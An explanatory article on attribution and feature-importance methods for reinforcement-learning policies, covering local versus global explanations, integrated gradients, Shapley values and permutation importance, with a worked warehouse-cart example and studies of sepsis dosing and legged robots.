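# Global and local explanations of a policy's actions: what attribution and feature importance can show

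## What does it mean to explain one action, and to explain a whole policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and receives a numerical reward after each action. Over many attempts, it adjusts how it acts to collect more total reward. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The policy is often a neural network, and nobody can tell why the agent braked or turned left by reading the numbers inside a large network. Attribution and feature-importance methods are one response to this problem. They score how much each input to the policy mattered, either to one action or to the policy as a whole.

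An observation, or feature, is one such input, for example a joint angle, a pixel or a blood-pressure reading. It differs from the state, which is the full situation of the environment and which the agent may observe only in part or in another form. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examines a policy that picks doses of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs for simulated sepsis patients. The simulator has 717 numbered states. Instead of the state's number, the policy receives 47 clinical measurements, and it chooses among 25 combinations of doses.

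The return is the total reward from some moment on, usually with later rewards discounted: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. In the sepsis model the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so without discounting the expected return is the chance of survival.

Visited states are the situations that arise when a policy runs, weighted by how often they arise. They depend on the policy, since a different dosing rule would lead patients through different conditions. They also differ from the states a policy could reach. Gross's policy can reach all 717 states, but some only rarely, so a count over states and an average over visits may give quite different results.

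### A cart with two observations

A small example makes the later distinctions easier to check by hand. A warehouse cart observes two yes-or-no facts at every step. "Obstacle near" is true in 2% of steps. "Told to go" is true in 50% of steps, whether or not an obstacle is near. The cart drives only if it is told to go and no obstacle is near.

| Obstacle near | Told to go | Share of steps | Action |
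|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 49% | stand still |
| no | yes | 49% | drive |
| yes | no | 1% | stand still |
| yes | yes | 1% | stand still |

In a real warehouse the 2% would depend partly on how the cart drives. Here it stays fixed.

### Local and global

A local explanation accounts for one action in one situation, while a global explanation accounts for how the policy acts over a stated range of situations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found that researchers do not agree on how to classify explanation methods for reinforcement learning. Most of the classification schemes still use both terms.

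Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, define an explanation as a simple model that stays close to the opaque one on some region of possible inputs. The explanation is global if the region contains every input relevant to the task, and local if the region is a ball of some radius around a single input. Their explanations are sets of logical rules, whereas attribution yields scores, but attribution can also be called local or global according to the range of situations it covers. It is unclear how large the ball can be before the explanation stops being local, and *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) calls both terms "fuzzy concepts".

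A more exact version comes from Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*. They write about classifiers, but a policy with two actions is a classifier. Take a situation x and a set K of features. Now draw a second situation z at random from those that agree with x on K. The local relevance of K at x is the probability that the model gives z the same output as x:

P[ f(z) = f(x) ], with z agreeing with x on K.

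The global relevance of K is the same probability, but with x also drawn at random. It equals the average of the local relevance over all situations, weighted by how common each situation is.

Suppose the cart has been told to go but stands still on a step where an obstacle is near. The local relevance of "obstacle near" is 1, because the cart stands still whenever an obstacle is near. The local relevance of "told to go" is only 0.02, because the cart drives in 98% of the steps where it has that order. A correct local explanation is therefore that the cart stood still on this step because an obstacle was near.

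The global figures are very different. For "told to go" the relevance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.9804. For "obstacle near" it is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, barely better than knowing nothing (0.5002). Globally, across the steps the cart meets, the order to go almost determines what the cart does, and the obstacle reading alone hardly helps to predict it.

Neither the local statement nor the global one implies the other. If obstacles were near in 60% of steps, the cart's rule would be the same and the local statement would still hold, but the global ranking would flip, because the relevance of "obstacle near" would rise to 0.80 and that of "told to go" would fall to 0.76. Now suppose a badly built cart drives if it is told to go *or* if an obstacle is near. With obstacles near in 2% of steps again, all its global relevance scores are identical to the original cart's. But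 the local statement is false of this cart, because it drives whenever an obstacle is near.

Explaining a whole policy is not always harder than explaining one action. According to *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), finding the smallest set of features that is enough to determine the output is computationally easier globally than locally for neural networks and decision trees. For linear models, the local version is easier. How interpretable a model is for one decision is therefore a poor guide to how interpretable it is overall.

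### Between one action and the whole policy

Many useful explanations cover more than one step but less than the whole policy. For example, an explanation can cover a single trajectory, which is one run of the agent from start to finish. It might mark the moments in a lost game of Pong that contributed most to the loss. Few researchers have tried this; Saulières counted only 13 works on sequences.

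Another option is a region around one state. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) changes the state one small step at a time and collects the connected set of states in which the action stays the same. In a simulation, when a trained taxi stands beside its passenger and picks them up, the region has 3 states, which differ only in the passenger's destination. If the taxi is moved by one cell, it drives instead. When the same taxi is heading south to fetch someone, the region has 125 states. Unlike a trajectory, a region can include states that the agent would never reach from its current one.

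The taxi example also supports explaining a policy by type of action. As the policy improved during training, the regions for pickups shrank and those for driving grew. An average over all actions would obscure these opposite changes.

An input's importance can also change during a movement. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, scored the inputs of a simulated four-legged robot at every moment as it recovered from a fall. The direction of gravity relative to its body scored highest while the robot was flipping itself over, and joint positions scored highest once it was standing up. A single ranking for the whole movement would not show this difference.

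All of these steps amount to choosing which situations to include and how much weight to give each. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) make this choice explicit by suggesting that local scores be averaged over a distribution the user picks. That distribution could be the agent's whole experience, a few especially informative states, or only the states where some feature has a given value.

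### Post hoc explanation and transparent policies

An explanation can be local or global whether it is post hoc or comes from a transparent policy, though people often confuse the two distinctions. A post hoc explanation is computed for a finished model whose own workings are not readable. A transparent policy is one that a person can read directly, such as a short decision tree. *TREX* (2026) distinguishes the two by timing, since a transparent policy is readable by design and post hoc methods are applied only after training.

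The cart's rule above is a transparent policy. Anyone who reads it can work out why the cart stopped on a particular step and how it acts in general. A decision tree is transparent in the same way, since one branch explains one action and the whole tree explains the policy. If a neural network had learned the same behaviour as the cart's rule, we would need a post hoc method to explain either the single stop or the general behaviour.

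Post hoc methods can also explain both single actions and whole policies. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao et al., 2024) presents a method that observes an agent from outside, groups the observations into a manageable number of described states, and records how often each action occurs in each state and where it leads. The resulting graph models the agent's general behaviour and also lets a user ask about a particular choice.

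Transparency is easy to confuse with global explanation because the literature tends to classify transparent policies as global. Saulières does so, reasoning that the main product is a readable policy and the explanation of any one action follows from it. The survey lists 54 works that build a readable policy directly and 34 that train a surrogate policy, a simpler model that imitates the original. A surrogate is itself transparent, but it is a post hoc explanation of the original.

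### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Explanations also differ in what their scores divide up. Beechey and colleagues separate three targets. Behaviour is the action or its probability. Outcomes are what the action leads to, in particular the expected return. Predictions are estimates of that return, made by either the agent or an onlooker.

Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. Each move subtracts 1 from the return, and reaching the goal adds 10. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the car turns right. A left turn would have reached the goal in the same number of moves, so the expected return is 8 either way. The sign's direction therefore gets credit for the car's behaviour but not for the outcome. At the second junction, however, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip,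 so the expected return is 9 if the car can read the sign and 4 if it has to guess.

Predictions differ from both. An onlooker who knows nothing about where the car is would estimate its return at 8.5, the average over the two junctions. After seeing "10 miles", the onlooker would lower the estimate to 8. The distance therefore gets a negative score for the prediction, even if the car doesn't use distances to choose its actions.

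A feature can matter to the outcome of an agent's actions but contribute nothing to a prediction of that outcome. Beechey and colleagues show this with a noughts-and-crosses agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw. In one position, the agent must block the opponent's line at once or lose. They computed Shapley values, which share credit among features, for each square of the board. When they explained the outcome, the opponent's two marks scored highest, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. When they explained the prediction, every square scored zero, because the expected return is zero in every position and no square helps to predict it. Several earlier papers had scored a network's estimate of the return, and Beechey and colleagues warn against reading such scores as explanations of how the agent acts.

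### What people conclude from the scores

An importance score is only a number attached to an input. People draw roughly five kinds of conclusions from it.

- *The policy uses this input.* Gross concluded that the sepsis policy relies mainly on how much fluid the patient received in the previous four hours. That input ranked first in 93.4% of the states the policy can reach.
- *The action would change if the input did.* Yu and colleagues read their saliency values this way: the higher the value, the more the robot's actions change as the signal varies.
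- *The policy has learned this concept.* Gross suggests that the sepsis policy "may have learned" a habit of continuing or adjusting the last dose, instead of responding to the state of the patient's organs. In a similar spirit, Saulières describes a heat map over a frame of the game Ms. Pac-Man as showing that the agent "has focused on" Ms. Pac-Man and the pills along the path to the right.
- *The sensor is needed for good performance.* Yu and colleagues found that four of their nine kinds of signal accounted for around 80% of the total importance, and called these the key ones. Simulated robots that learned from those four alone did about as well as robots with all nine, and results dropped sharply when key signals were missing.
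- *The policy will behave this way elsewhere.* Gross worries that the dosing habit could fail on patients unlike those in the model. Yu and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion about their ranking: they trained new trotting and bounding policies on rough ground, and the same signals came out on top.

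## How do attribution methods divide one action among the observations?

All of these conclusions start from scores for single actions, and those scores depend heavily on the attribution method. Most methods belong to one of four families. They take the policy's gradient, add up gradients along a path, replace one input and compare the outputs, or reveal the inputs one at a time in every possible order.

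In the formulas below, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is what the policy observes, and f(x) is the probability that it takes the action of interest. For the warehouse cart, f is the probability of driving. In the main example, the cart has an order to go but stands still because an obstacle is near, so f(x) = 0.

### The gradient

The simplest score is the slope of the policy at the current observation:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at x.

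The gradient measures how fast the probability of the action changes when input i changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. For a neural network, one backward pass computes this rate for every input.

When observations are yes-or-no readings, the gradient depends on how the policy treats values in between, which never occur. In the cart example, let o be 1 if an obstacle is near and g be 1 if there is an order to go, and 0 otherwise. The formula f = g(1 − o) reproduces the cart's behaviour. When the cart has an order to go but stops for an obstacle, the slopes of f are −1 for the obstacle and 0 for the order, which looks sensible. The formula f = g(1 − o)² gives the same action in all four situations, but both of its slopes at that stop are 0.

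Gradients can also assign zero importance to a continuous reading that determines the action. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. A policy that always brakes above a certain speed has the same flat region, so at high speed a gradient method attributes none of the braking to speed.

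Gradients also depend on units. The gradient for a joint angle in radians is about 57 times the gradient for the same angle in degrees, so ranking observations by raw gradient can give a different order when the units change.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to compare the observation with a baseline b, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. The method moves in a straight line from b to x, averages the slope for each input along the way, and multiplies that average by how far the input moved:

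IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance from the baseline is 2, so x scores 1. Multiplying by the distance also cancels the units of x. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations in practice.

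Integrated gradients scores sum to the output minus its baseline value, f(x) − f(b), because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total rise. This property is called completeness. The scores therefore divide up a difference between two outputs, whereas a plain gradient describes sensitivity at one point.

With "no obstacle, no order" as the cart's baseline, the formula g(1 − o) gives the obstacle a score of −½ and the order +½. The scores must sum to zero because the cart stands still at both ends of the path. Under g(1 − o)², the scores are −⅓ and +⅓. They still depend on the formula's values between yes and no, but those values no longer make them zero.

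A good baseline is harder to find for a policy than for an image classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input on which the model's output is near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. But a policy must choose an action for every observation, and zero is often an ordinary reading, such as a joint angle in a normal posture. One solution is to average over many baselines, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) writes integrated gradients in this general form. The scores then sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines, a property called completeness. The same paper proves that completeness does not guarantee that an input's score predicts how the policy would respond to a change in that input.

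### Removing or masking an input

Another approach needs no gradients, only the ability to run the policy on altered observations:

maskᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced).

An input's score is the change in the action's probability when only that input is replaced. The replacement might be a fixed value, a value from another moment or, for part of a game screen, a blur.

If we replaced the cart's obstacle reading with readings from random steps, the cart would drive 98% of the time, so the obstacle scores 0 − 0.98 = −0.98. Replacing the order changes nothing while the obstacle is there, so the order scores 0. Each score is easy to interpret alone, but the scores aren't complete, because they don't add up to the difference between this moment and the average. The cart drives in 49% of all steps, so that difference is 0 − 0.49 = −0.49, half the sum of the scores.

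Redundant inputs cause a worse problem, because masking one input at a time misses any input that has a backup. The badly built cart drives if it has an order or if an obstacle is near. When both are true, it still drives if either input is masked alone, so both inputs score zero, even though masking both would stop it.

LIME, a popular method from 2016, changes several inputs at once. As Saulières describes its use on agents, it perturbs the state many times, gives more weight to versions close to the original, and fits a linear model to the policy's responses. The linear model's coefficients are the scores, and they depend on how quickly a version's weight falls with its distance from the original. If each changed reading cuts a version's weight to a quarter, the fit around the cart's stop gives −0.8 for the obstacle and +0.2 for the order. If all four situations count equally, it gives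 −0.5 and +0.5.

### Shapley values

Shapley values account for backups by considering every combination of inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to share a payoff among players who earned it together. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always gives it a majority. Each party comes second in a third of the possible sequences, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓, including the one with 2 seats.

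For a policy, the players are the inputs. Let v(S) be the probability of the action when only the inputs in the set S are known. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

summed over all sets S that leave i out. The bracket is what learning input i adds to S. The fraction in front is the share of sequences in which exactly the members of S come before i. The whole sum is the average change on learning input i, over all sequences in which the inputs could be revealed.

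For the cart, we can replace each unknown input with its average over visited states. If we know nothing, the probability of driving is 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. If we know only that an obstacle is near, it is 0, and if we know only that the order is to go, it is 0.98.

| Sequence of revealing | Probability of driving | Change from obstacle | Change from order to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle, then order to go | 0.49 → 0 → 0 | −0.49 | 0 |
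| order to go, then obstacle | 0.49 → 0.98 → 0 | −0.98 | +0.49 |
| average | | **−0.735** | **+0.245** |

The scores sum to −0.49, the output (0) minus the baseline value (0.49). The order gets a positive score even though the cart stands still, because knowing about the order makes driving more likely if the obstacle isn't yet known. The scores for the action "stand still" have the opposite signs.

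In an ordinary moment with an order to go and no obstacle, the cart drives. Learning only that the path is clear raises the probability that it drives from 0.49 to 0.50.

| Sequence of revealing | Probability of driving | Change from clear path | Change from order to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear path, then order to go | 0.49 → 0.50 → 1 | +0.01 | +0.50 |
| order to go, then clear path | 0.49 → 0.98 → 1 | +0.02 | +0.49 |
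| average | | **+0.015** | **+0.495** |

These sum to 0.51, or 1 − 0.49. The clear path gets almost no credit, although the cart would not have moved without it. The path is clear so often that learning it is clear hardly changes the expected action.

Each score is an average over combinations of observations, and it is easy to mistake one term of that average for the whole score. Beechey and colleagues report that they misinterpreted some scores for a simulated taxi in an earlier paper, partly because they had considered only some of the combinations.

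### Why this average and no other

Shapley's argument for this particular average was that it is the only one to satisfy four conditions, or axioms.

- *Efficiency.* The scores sum to the output with everything known minus the output with nothing known. This is completeness under another name.
- *Symmetry.* Two inputs that add the same amount to every combination get the same score.
- *Nullity.* An input that adds nothing to any combination scores zero.
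- *Linearity.* If a policy is a weighted mixture of two others, its scores are the same mixture of theirs.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof, which breaks a game into simple pieces, each of which contributes a value only when every member of some group is present. The cart's stop has three pieces. Knowing about the obstacle contributes −0.49, knowing about the order contributes +0.49, and knowing both contributes a further −0.49. Efficiency and nullity assign each single-input piece entirely to its own input, and symmetry splits the joint piece equally between the two inputs. Linearity then adds the pieces, which gives −0.49 − 0.245 = −0.735 for the obstacle and 0.49 − 0.245 = +0.245 for the order.

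Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Sharing the total equally among all inputs satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but it gives credit to inputs that have no effect.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy similar axioms but can divide credit differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input along the whole path. Shapley values give each input ½ because neither can raise the minimum without the other. The researchers concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

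### What would the agent do if it saw less?

The axioms don't specify v. A trained policy is defined only for complete observations, so it doesn't determine what the agent would do if it couldn't read part of a road sign. Beechey and colleagues address this with SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), a framework that treats the policy as a game among its features, with the probability of an action as the payoff. To show how much the attributions depend on v, they return to the self-driving car at its first junction, where the sign points right and shows 10 miles.

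Imagine two cars that both turn right when they see the whole sign. Car A follows the direction and picks a turn at random if the direction is hidden. Car B turns right if it sees either the direction or the 10 miles, and picks a turn at random if it sees neither.

| | Chance of turning right: sees nothing | Direction only | Distance only | Both | Score for direction | Score for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
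| Car A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Car B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The cars act identically when they see the whole sign, but their attributions differ because they would act differently if part of the sign were missing.

There are several ways to fill this gap. One could train a new policy for each subset of inputs, but it would solve a different problem and might not resemble the original. One could feed in a special value meaning "unknown", but a policy that never saw the value in training has no reason to treat it that way. SVERL instead averages the policy's own behaviour over visited states that match what is known:

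v(S) = Σ p(s′ | x_S) π(s′, a), summed over states s′.

Here π(s′, a) is the probability of action a in state s′, and p(s′ | x_S) is the fraction of visits to states that agree with x on S in which the agent is in s′. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all policies that use only S, this one is closest to the original in average squared error.

The car's route has only one other junction, where the sign points left and shows 2 miles. The direction or the distance alone is therefore enough to identify the junction. Given either one, SVERL's average assigns probability 1 to turning right, so each scores 0.25. These are Car B's scores, and Car A would get the same ones even though it never uses the distance, because the formula depends only on what the policy does in visited states, where the two cars act identically.

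The attributions also depend on which number represents the action. Some earlier work applied SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, directly to the chosen action. If actions are coded as 0 for left, 1 for straight on and 2 for right, the average of left and right is straight on, which the agent may never choose. SVERL therefore uses action probabilities. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, it uses the policy's mean action.

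### Dividing the return instead of the action

SVERL uses a separate game to score outcomes. In this game, v(S) is the expected return if the agent has only the inputs in S whenever it visits the state being explained, and full information everywhere else. Any loss of return therefore comes from acting with less information in that one state.

At the second junction, reading the sign instead of guessing raises the expected return from 4 to 9. If the car behaves like Car A, the direction gets all 5 points of the difference, but if it behaves like Car B, direction and distance get 2.5 points each. The outcome scores therefore also depend on how we assume the car behaves when information is missing.

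An observation's scores for behaviour, outcomes and predictions can differ in sign as well as size. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with two-letter codes made of A and B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right, which leaves AB and BA. This clue gets a large positive score for the next guess and for the return, because it narrows down the possible codes. Its score for the *prediction* of the return is negative, because a clue of zero correct letters would have left only one code, and the expected result would have been better.

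Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because the number of subsets doubles with each added input. The sepsis policy's 47 measurements have about 140 trillion subsets. Beechey and colleagues' largest exact example was a Minesweeper board of 16 squares. One shortcut is to sample random sequences. Another, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, but weights the subsets so that a fit to all of them gives the exact Shapley values.

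Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to estimate Shapley values. One network receives observations with random parts hidden and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Partial information doesn't determine the exact probabilities, so the network learns their average given the visible parts, which is v(S). Another network learns to output the scores for any state, and a final correction makes them sum to the right total. Explaining outcomes is harder because each pair of a state and a subset defines a new policy to evaluate. For this, they use a single value network that takes the state and the subset as extra inputs.

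### Conditional and marginal averaging

SVERL's rule is an example of conditional averaging: unknown inputs take values that fit the known ones. The main alternative is marginal averaging, which keeps the known inputs and draws the unknown ones from visited states regardless of whether they fit. For a general model, with X a random visited state, the two rules are

conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over states where X_S = x_S

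marginal: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over all states.

They agree if the inputs are independent, as the cart's are, so its scores above hold under both. To separate them, add a warning lamp that lights exactly when an obstacle is near. The cart observes the lamp but its rule ignores it. At the stop, the scores become:

| | Obstacle | Lamp | Order to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −0.327 | −0.327 | +0.163 |
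| Marginal | −0.735 | 0 | +0.245 |

Conditional averaging gives the unused lamp the same score as the obstacle, because the lamp alone is enough to predict that the cart will stop. Marginal averaging gives the lamp a score of zero, but it has to query the policy on an input with a lit lamp and no obstacle, which never occurs. This is harmless when the policy is a one-line rule, but a neural network may respond arbitrarily to such an input because training never covered it.

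*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the marginal rule. The original SHAP paper had proposed conditional averaging and treated the marginal version as a convenient approximation, which led other researchers to try to improve on it. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version is the right one. They distinguish a real-world quantity from the number that enters the program. An obstacle and a lit lamp occur together in the world, but one can change the program's obstacle reading and leave its lamp reading alone. Marginal averaging computes the effect of that intervention.

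In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) applied conditional averaging to a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored 7 of its 10 inputs. All seven still received non-zero scores. Someone using such scores to check whether a model uses a patient's sex could therefore wrongly conclude that it does.

They also point out a problem for robots, whose readings are mostly continuous. If no recorded state shares an exact value with the current one, any single reading is enough to identify the current state. The first input in a sequence then gets all the credit, so across all orderings every input ends up with the same score, regardless of what the model does. Grouping similar values avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as similar.

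Beechey and colleagues know these objections and still prefer conditional averaging. They argue that trained networks use nearly every input at least a little, and that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. The first argument is less convincing than the second, because an input that a network barely uses can still get a large conditional score if it is correlated with one that the network relies on.

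The choice between marginal and conditional averaging depends on what the scores are for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes marginal averaging as true to the model and conditional averaging as true to the data. An engineer who wants to know whether the cart's program reads the lamp should use marginal averaging. Someone who wants to know which observations are enough to predict the cart's actions should use conditional averaging, and for that purpose the lamp is as good as the obstacle sensor.

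In practice, the choice often depends on the software's default. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used Shapley tools default to marginal averaging, which partly reverses the original proposal. A still simpler rule may be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of analysts in high-stakes settings, participants rated as clearest a version that draws each missing input separately, although this produces even more impossible combinations.

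### The baseline is part of the question

Even with one method and one averaging rule, the scores at the cart's stop can change completely. These are all Shapley values for the same policy at the same moment:

| What stands in for unknown readings | Baseline probability of driving | Obstacle | Order to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no order | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| No obstacle, order to go | 1 | −1 | 0 |
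| Visited states, obstacle near in 2% of steps | 0.49 | −0.735 | +0.245 |
| Visited states, obstacle near in 60% of steps | 0.20 | −0.3 | +0.1 |

The first row compares the stop with the behaviour of a parked cart, which also stands still, so the scores cancel out. The second row compares it with what the cart would normally do given the same order, and attributes the stop entirely to the obstacle. The last two rows compare the stop with the cart's average behaviour in two different warehouses. Both scores are less than half as large in the busier warehouse, although the cart follows the same rule in both.

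None of these rows is a mistake. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that because there are many Shapley values, the uniqueness result is "meaningless" as a reason to trust any one of them. That is a little harsh, since the axioms do fix the scores once v is chosen, though they can't determine which v to choose. Sarpong and Commey similarly conclude that every attribution method defines importance through assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, path or range of perturbations. They recommend that researchers publish those choices with the scores. For the cart, that means reporting the 2% along with the −0.735.

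## How is an observation's importance measured across a whole policy?

Even with its baseline stated, a score of −0.735 describes only one stop by one cart. An engineer who has to decide which sensors to maintain wants a single number for each input, covering everything the policy does. Four measures are in common use, and each estimates something different:

- *Averaging local scores* over visited states estimates how much an input moves the policy's actions on a typical step.
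- *Permuting an input*, or shuffling its readings among steps, estimates how often the action would change if the reading had nothing to do with the current situation.
- *Cutting an input out* of the trained policy estimates how badly that policy does without it.
- *Retraining without the input* estimates how well a new policy could do without it.

People call all four results "importance", but for the warehouse cart they disagree about which input matters more.

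### Averaging local scores

These are the cart's Shapley values for the probability of driving, in all four situations it meets:

| Situation | Share of steps | Obstacle sensor | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle near, told to go | 1% | −0.735 | +0.245 |
| path clear, told to go | 49% | +0.015 | +0.495 |
| path clear, told to wait | 49% | +0.005 | −0.495 |
| obstacle near, told to wait | 1% | −0.245 | −0.245 |
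| **average** | | **0** | **0** |
| **average of absolute values** | | **0.0196** | **0.49** |

The plain averages are zero because averaging v(S) over all visited states gives the overall probability of driving, 0.49, whichever inputs S contains, so revealing one more input adds nothing on average. The same is true of any policy and any action when conditional averaging fills in the unknown inputs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes a global Shapley value for predictive models that is this plain average. It is informative only when the local values measure something that doesn't average to zero, such as a reduction in error.

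For actions, the usual solution is to average absolute values. This gives 0.0196 for the obstacle sensor and 0.49 for the order, so the order looks 25 times as important. Taking absolute values removes the signs, so the averages don't show that a nearby obstacle makes the cart stop.

The average also depends heavily on how common each situation is. Averaged over only the steps where an obstacle is near, the obstacle sensor scores 0.49 and the order 0.245. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated warehouse, where a feature called "good shelf" was far more important for loading than for the whole policy on average. Ranking features separately for each action would avoid this problem with little extra work.

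Real policies have many more inputs, and combining their scores takes more decisions. The four-legged robot studied by Yu and colleagues has 64 inputs of nine types, including 12 joint positions, 12 joint torques and 3 components of the direction of gravity. To rank the nine types, they proceeded as follows:

1. At each moment, compute integrated gradients for every action output and every input, with an all-zero baseline, and add up the absolute values over the outputs.
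2. Subtract the average score over all inputs and moments, and replace any negative result with zero.
3. Divide by the largest remaining score, so that all scores lie between 0 and 1.
4. Add up each input's scores over the whole movement.
5. Average these totals over the inputs of each type.
6. Divide each type's average by the sum over all nine types to get a percentage.

Taking absolute values stops opposite effects on different joints from cancelling, but the scores no longer add up to a change in the robot's actions. Yu and colleagues introduced the subtraction in step 2 to make their saliency maps clearer, but the ranking uses the same reduced scores, so an input with a few high peaks ranks above one with a steady influence just below average. Step 5 stops a type from ranking high merely because it has many inputs.

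The all-zero baseline is more questionable because it doesn't match any posture the robot can take. The gravity reading always has length one, and the knees only bend between 52.5 and 154.5 degrees. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the distance from the baseline, so it favours readings that never come near zero over those that often do, such as joint velocities. Joint positions ranked first, and this may account for part of their lead.

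The top four types were joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity, which together made up around 80% of the total. The main types stayed the same at stride frequencies of 1, 2 and 5 cycles per second, and when Yu and colleagues used each type's highest score instead of its average. Using the highest score did change their order, moving gravity ahead of joint positions.

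The 80% also excludes one input, a clock signal that tracks the robot's position in its stride during trotting and bounding. Yu and colleagues left it out of the ranking because it isn't a sensor, but the robot fails to learn a rhythmic gait without it. In a separate analysis, the clock accounted for 28% of the importance for trotting and 38% for bounding, more than any type of sensor. Including it reduces the key sensors' share from 80% to roughly 58% for trotting and 50% for bounding.

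### Permuting an input

Permutation requires only a recording of the policy's observations and the ability to rerun the policy. We shuffle one input's readings among the recorded steps, leave everything else in place, and count how often the policy now chooses a different action. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which are collections of decision trees.

A shuffled obstacle reading differs from the true one in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92% of steps. The difference changes the cart's action only when the cart has an order to go, which is half the time, so permutation changes 1.96% of actions. A shuffled order is wrong half the time and matters whenever the path is clear, so it changes 49% of actions. These rates equal the mean absolute Shapley values, 0.0196 and 0.49.

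The two measures match because the cart's rule is simple and its inputs are independent. They differ for a cart that drives when exactly one of two switches is on, where each switch is on half the time. Permuting either switch's values changes half of the actions, but each switch has a mean absolute Shapley value of 0.25 because Shapley values split the credit between the two switches.

Permutation takes little compute, since it needs only one more run over the recording for each input, and it works on policies that have no gradients. Its main drawback, which marginal averaging shares, is that shuffling correlated sensors can produce impossible combinations of readings.

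### Counting reward instead of actions

Both measures so far treat every change of action alike. For the cart, a needless stop counts as much as driving into a shelf.

Suppose the cart earns 1 for each step on which it drives as ordered along a clear path, and loses 1,000 for each collision. A working cart drives in 49% of steps and never collides, so it earns 0.49 per step on average. We can now compare the four ways in which one of its inputs could get stuck:

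| Fault | Actions changed | Reward per step | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle sensor stuck at "clear" | 1% | −9.51 | 10 |
| obstacle sensor stuck at "near" | 49% | 0 | 0.49 |
| order stuck at "wait" | 49% | 0 | 0.49 |
| order stuck at "go" | 49% | 0.49 | 0 |

An obstacle sensor stuck at "clear" changes the fewest actions but does by far the most damage. It sends the cart into an obstacle in 1% of steps, which lowers the reward by an average of 10 per step. An order stuck at "wait" stops the cart completely but lowers the reward by only 0.49 per step. Measured by lost reward, the obstacle sensor is about 20 times as important as the order, although it ranks below the order when measured by changed actions.

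The reversal comes from measuring reward, not from using a stuck sensor instead of a shuffled one. When we shuffle the readings and measure reward, it falls by 9.81 per step for the obstacle sensor and by 0.245 for the order.

Beechey and colleagues' SVERL framework includes a global measure of this kind. It hides inputs in every state, not just the one being explained, and calculates the return of the resulting policy. For the cart's reward per step, this gives the obstacle sensor 9.81 and the order 0.24. The two values add up to the difference between the average reward of a working cart (0.49) and that of a cart that sees nothing and drives at random 49% of the time (-9.56).

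Beechey and colleagues suggest that, for a self-driving car, road markings may be globally important because they help in many states, whereas seeing a pedestrian helps a great deal in only a few. The cart example shows that an input that helps in only a few states can still have the highest global importance if mistakes are serious enough.

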